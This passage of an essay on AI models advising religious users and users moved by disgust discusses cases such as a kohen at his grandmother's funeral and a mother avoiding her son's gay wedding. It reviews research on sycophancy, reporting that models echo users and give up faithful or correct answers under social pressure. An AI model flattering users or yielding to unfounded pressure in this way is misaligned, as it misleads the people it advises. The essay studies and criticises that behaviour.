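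The ethic of divinity matters most to religious people. In interviews with 80 adults in India and the United States, religious conservatives in both countries used it more than religious liberals did, for example when explaining why a dying person should not commit suicide, and the differences between the two countries were small. A questionnaire study in 19 countries found average purity scores ranging from 2.5 out of 5 in Ireland to 4.2 in Egypt. Muslims averaged 3.9, Christians 3.2 and people with no religion 2.5. These comparisons are rough, because several questions were about chastity and people in different countries seem to have understood some of them differently.

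In Haidt's doctoral research, students at elite universities treated harmless but offensive acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog, as matters of convention or taste. Most other people he asked said these acts were wrong for everyone, everywhere. Students like these may have more in common with the people who build chatbots than with the people who use them.

Religions also differ in what they treat as moral. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, gave a list of 50 norms to about 50 people from each of four religions and to 50 secular people. Ten of the norms came from each religion. The researchers asked whether each person's judgment about a norm was a *moral* one, then grouped the norms that received similar answers. Secular participants' moral group contained eight norms, all about harm, justice or rights. Muslims also included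 nine of the ten Muslim norms, which ranged from eating halal meat to not leaving shoes upside down, and Mormons included seven of their ten. Jewish participants had the same moral group as secular participants, and most of the Jewish norms fell into a separate, non-moral group. The Hindu answers showed no clear division.

Fifty people are too few to represent a religion, although a second round with new participants gave much the same results. The Jewish participants' answers suggest how a model could misunderstand the grandson. He may consider the rule binding on him without thinking it immoral for anyone to enter the chapel. In that case, assuring him that going in wouldn't be immoral doesn't answer his question.

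### What discounting gets wrong

A model that discounts the rule might reply, "There's no health risk in being near the coffin. Go in and be with your family, because that's what she would have wanted." The first sentence is true, but in the second the model makes the grandson's decision for him and guesses at the wishes of his grandmother, who may have been proud that he kept the rule.

Supporters of discounting can fairly say that this is a bad version of their policy. A travel agent can book a kosher meal without believing in kosher law. Likewise, a model can give impurity no weight as evidence about right and wrong and still help a man who lives by a purity rule, but only if it recognises that he does.

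*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often fail to recognise this. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 555 personal dilemmas from seven religious traditions and a secular one. Each imaginary user described a problem, received advice, and then pushed for the answer they wanted. Two judge models scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in that tradition would say).

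When the user's faith wasn't mentioned, the average scores after the push differed by 0.55 between the best-served and worst-served traditions. The average for the two traditions with the most binding rules was below zero. Kadous and colleagues describe a "secular therapeutic default", in which models treat religious rulings as options and guilt as something to get rid of. Adding one line saying that the user was a practising believer cut the gap to 0.31 and raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point. The models could therefore do a good deal to help these users, but didn't do it without being told of their faith. With that line, models usually gave a faithful first answer but often abandoned it under pressure. A one-page guide to the tradition helped them keep to it.

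These scores show how well advice matches a tradition's texts, as two language models read them, which may differ from how well it serves the user. In one case, a Catholic must make medical decisions for a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave advice in line with Catholic teaching and got +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what a sensible proxy would do. It said that the father's own choice would carry great weight if he was competent and nobody was pressuring him, and a judge gave it −1. But the user had asked for a secular view, and they were discussing the father's death, not the user's. The low score shows that the model departed from Catholic teaching, but not whether it should have refused to answer.

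Believers may also get less help when they don't mention religion. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, put 150 everyday questions to 27 models and gave full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The models mentioned religion less than a sample of 1,125 Americans expected. The size of that gap means little, because the researchers had picked the 150 questions with the largest mismatches from a pool of 343. It is more informative that the models mentioned religion more readily for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than for practical ones about grief, marriage or addiction. A newly widowed man who asks how to get through the first week may hear about therapists and support groups but not about a priest or an imam.

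### Judging oneself and judging others

*The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* (Dungan, Chakroff and Young, 2017) complicates the idea that people apply purity rules mainly to themselves. The researchers asked roughly 130 Americans to imagine 20 unpleasant things, half of them harmful, such as breaking a leg, and half impure, such as French-kissing a cousin. Some participants rated how wrong it would be to choose these things for themselves, and others how wrong it would be to choose them for a friend.

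| Average wrongness, on a 100-point scale | For oneself | For a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 53 |
| Impure | 49 | 48 |

People were much more lenient about harm when they would suffer it themselves, but they were no more lenient about impurity when it would affect themselves. That helps explain why the grandson doesn't see his rule as a private preference he can waive. It may also help explain why a parent feels entitled to condemn what a grown son does with his own body. Dungan and colleagues quote the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who says of taboos in Ghana that intentions make no difference: "You're polluted. You need to get clean."

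The ratings describe what people think and don't give the mother any authority over her son. Her request differs from the grandson's in who is harmed if the judgment is mistaken. If the rule about the dead has no basis, the grandson has missed a seat beside his cousins, and he accepted that. If the mother's revulsion has no basis, her son marries without her there and his boyfriend gains in-laws who refused to come to the wedding, though neither of them agreed to live by her reaction. A judgment that burdens other people therefore needs better support than one that governs only the person who holds it.

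The distinction is not always clear. Nobody is obliged to attend a wedding, so the mother is also deciding about her own conduct, and the grandson's relatives may feel hurt when he stays outside. Purity rules can also restrict other people. A husband might ask how to keep his wife out of the kitchen while she menstruates. If she follows the rule by choice, a model can help them both, but if he wants to impose it on her, his request is more like the mother's. A rule for oneself can also be dangerous, as when a diabetic wants to fast. The model should then explain the danger and mention any religious exemption for illness.

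### What reproducing does for the mother

A model that reproduces her disgust might answer: "Yes, stay away. Your body is telling you that something is wrong, and you shouldn't have to celebrate it." This reply contains no facts about the boyfriend and doesn't mention how her absence would affect her son. If the mother sees the couple as filthy when they aren't, which Nussbaum calls projective disgust, the reply confirms her mistaken view.

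A model that echoed the local majority instead would help her son only where most people approve of same-sex marriage. In practice, a model may echo the mother. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users when agreement isn't warranted, and the models in the stigma tests did the same. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who read a sycophantic model's reply to an imagined personal conflict were 28 per cent less willing to repair it than those who read a less agreeable reply. In live chats the reduction was 10 per cent. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person (in the mother's case, her son) and that person's point of view.

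### Do people take moral advice from a model?

People often rate models' moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

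The study measured whether advice sounds good to strangers. Some of the advice's appeal may come from polished wording, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier comparison between ChatGPT and undergraduates. The raters also didn't have to live with the results, as the mother will if her son is no longer speaking to her by July.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether advice changes what people think. In one of their dilemmas, you promise to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then learn you could get $300 online. British participants said what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one), and answered again after reading advice from a model. Across two dilemmas, their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points. They rated the advice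 higher when it recommended generosity, but selfish advice changed their answers more, perhaps because most had started out generous and had further to move toward the selfish end.

In another experiment, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The advice without reasons, which contained only a recommendation and a summary of the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive, and absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious nonsense and otherwise defer to the recommendation.

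The "good" reasons were fairly weak, though. One was that your uncle will likely understand. The summary also repeated that the laptop would fetch $300, the main reason for breaking the promise, so even the people who supposedly got no reasons were reminded of one. Even so, a model that tells the mother to stay away could influence her a good deal, and adding arguments to the recommendation wouldn't guarantee that she weighed them.

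### Pressure from the right and wrong directions

Suppose a model advises the mother to go and she answers that her priest and her whole family disagree. A good adviser would want to know why they disagree before changing the advice. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models respond to such pressure selectively. They asked questions with two possible answers, then told the model that experts or most people favoured one of them, without saying why. The favoured answer was sometimes the one the test counts as right and sometimes the other.

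| | Wrong answers the model corrected under pressure | Right answers the model abandoned under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral questions, reasoning first | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral questions, told to ignore others' opinions | 17.2% | 16.3% |

Kim and Flanigan divide the first rate by the second for each model and average the results. The average is 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morals, where 1 means that a model follows good and bad pressure equally often. Reasoning made the models yield more often to both kinds of pressure, and an instruction to judge independently made them yield less often to both.

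The result is less damning than it looks because the models got only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions right before any pressure, no better than chance. This is strange, since models have scored very well on ethics datasets elsewhere, and it undermines the comparison. If the "right" labels have no connection with a model's answers, pressure will change right and wrong answers equally often, whatever the model understands. The results for answers in which a model had over 90 per cent confidence are more convincing. Under pressure, models abandoned 41 per cent of these on moral questions and 19 per cent on factual ones. None of the nine models was newer than the Qwen3 family or stronger than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o gave way on only 13 per cent of the moral answers that counted as right. Current models may do better, but those in Kadous and colleagues' tests were much newer and still gave way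 to users.

### Two explaining answers

A model that explains could tell the grandson:

"I'm sorry about your grandmother. The exceptions for a kohen cover parents, children and a few other close relatives, but not grandparents, so you would normally stay out of the building while she is inside. You could ask the funeral home whether you can listen from outside, since some set up a loudspeaker for kohanim. At the cemetery, you can usually stand on a path at least about two metres from the nearest grave. Your rabbi can tell you whether trees or a canopy there make a difference. You may also want to tell your family beforehand why you'll be standing apart."

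This answer explains the rule as someone who keeps it would. It leaves out where ideas of contamination come from and whether they make sense, because the believer didn't ask. If he later writes that he has begun to doubt the rule, the model can discuss both.

The mother did ask whether to act on her reaction, so her answer needs to examine it:

"Many parents who love a gay son have felt this. Is it the sight of two men together that upsets you, or something about how this man behaves? If he is unkind or controlling, that matters, and I'd like to hear more. If it's the sight of them, the feeling may come from what you grew up with, and you can't learn much from it about whether he'll be a good husband. You may also believe that the marriage is wrong. Some people who believe this stay away because they think attending means approving, and others go because they think it only shows love for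 their child. Your son will probably be hurt if you don't come, and he may remember it for years. You don't have to feel happy to go, and you could leave after the ceremony."

If she decides to go, the model could suggest a plan for when the feeling comes. One if-then rule that Kurth suggests in Scientific American, for someone disgusted by members of a minority, is to "relax and be friendly".

### Objections to explaining

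Explaining where a belief came from can be condescending. If the grandson asked about cemetery paths and was told that his rule probably began as a defence against infection, he could reasonably feel treated as a specimen. Developers can largely avoid this by having the model discuss a belief's origins only when the user is questioning that belief. They should also check that the model treats secular beliefs the same way. If it traces a Muslim's modesty to her upbringing but never traces an atheist's love of personal freedom to his, it is presenting the secular outlook as neutral.

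A more serious risk is that the model will explain away a sound conviction. Suppose the mother writes only that her son's boyfriend makes her skin crawl. She may have noticed, without putting it into words, that he answers questions for her son and reads his messages. If the model gently explained her reaction as learned prejudice, it would persuade her to distrust an accurate warning. Midgley believed disgust can contain hidden thoughts like this one, so the model should ask what the user has seen before suggesting where the feeling came from. Asking won't always work, because people can't always say what they noticed. But the mother could still imagine a woman who behaved the same way, and if that woman would make her skin crawl too, her reaction is about conduct.

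Critics can also say that explaining hides a verdict behind neutrality. The answer to the mother does lean towards going, since it ends with her son's hurt and suggests a way to make attending easier but no kind way to decline. Researchers often treat this style as impartial. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, the "neutral" chatbot presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, but somebody still has to choose those perspectives. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) found that models were consistently more positive about some religious conversions than about the same conversions in reverse. The researchers don't call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts, but a user considering a single conversion couldn't see the pattern.

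A model can't be perfectly neutral, so its leaning should be made visible. Developers can look for it by changing details, for instance by making the couple a man and a woman of different faiths and checking whether the model still says as much to the parent about the child's hurt. When the reasons favour one side, the model should say so. It could tell the mother, "I think the disgust alone is a poor reason to stay away. Whether your faith allows you to attend is a separate question for you to decide." Under the companies' rules on contested questions, a model should generally keep its opinions to itself, but it could still say that a feeling is weak evidence. Stating an opinion openly lets her disagree with it. But people seem to defer to recommendations, so the model should make them sparingly and be clear about which part of the decision they cover.

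Explaining a user's disgust doesn't help when a model has to act. Suppose the mother's assistant can send email, and she tells it to decline the invitation and cancel the hotel. The assistant should check once that she means it, especially if the booking is non-refundable, and then do as she says, because her attendance is hers to decide. If she tells it to write to the other guests that the boyfriend has a disease he doesn't have, it should refuse, because the lie would harm him whatever she feels. Both decisions depend on who has the right to decide and who would be harmed.

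Sometimes there is no user to consult. An AI system that schedules work for a funeral company might find a cremation booked for the next morning and a note in the file that the dead man was a Muslim. Most Muslims regard cremation as forbidden, but he may have left the faith or asked for it himself. The system can't tell, and a cremation can't be undone, so it should hold the booking and have a person ring the family.
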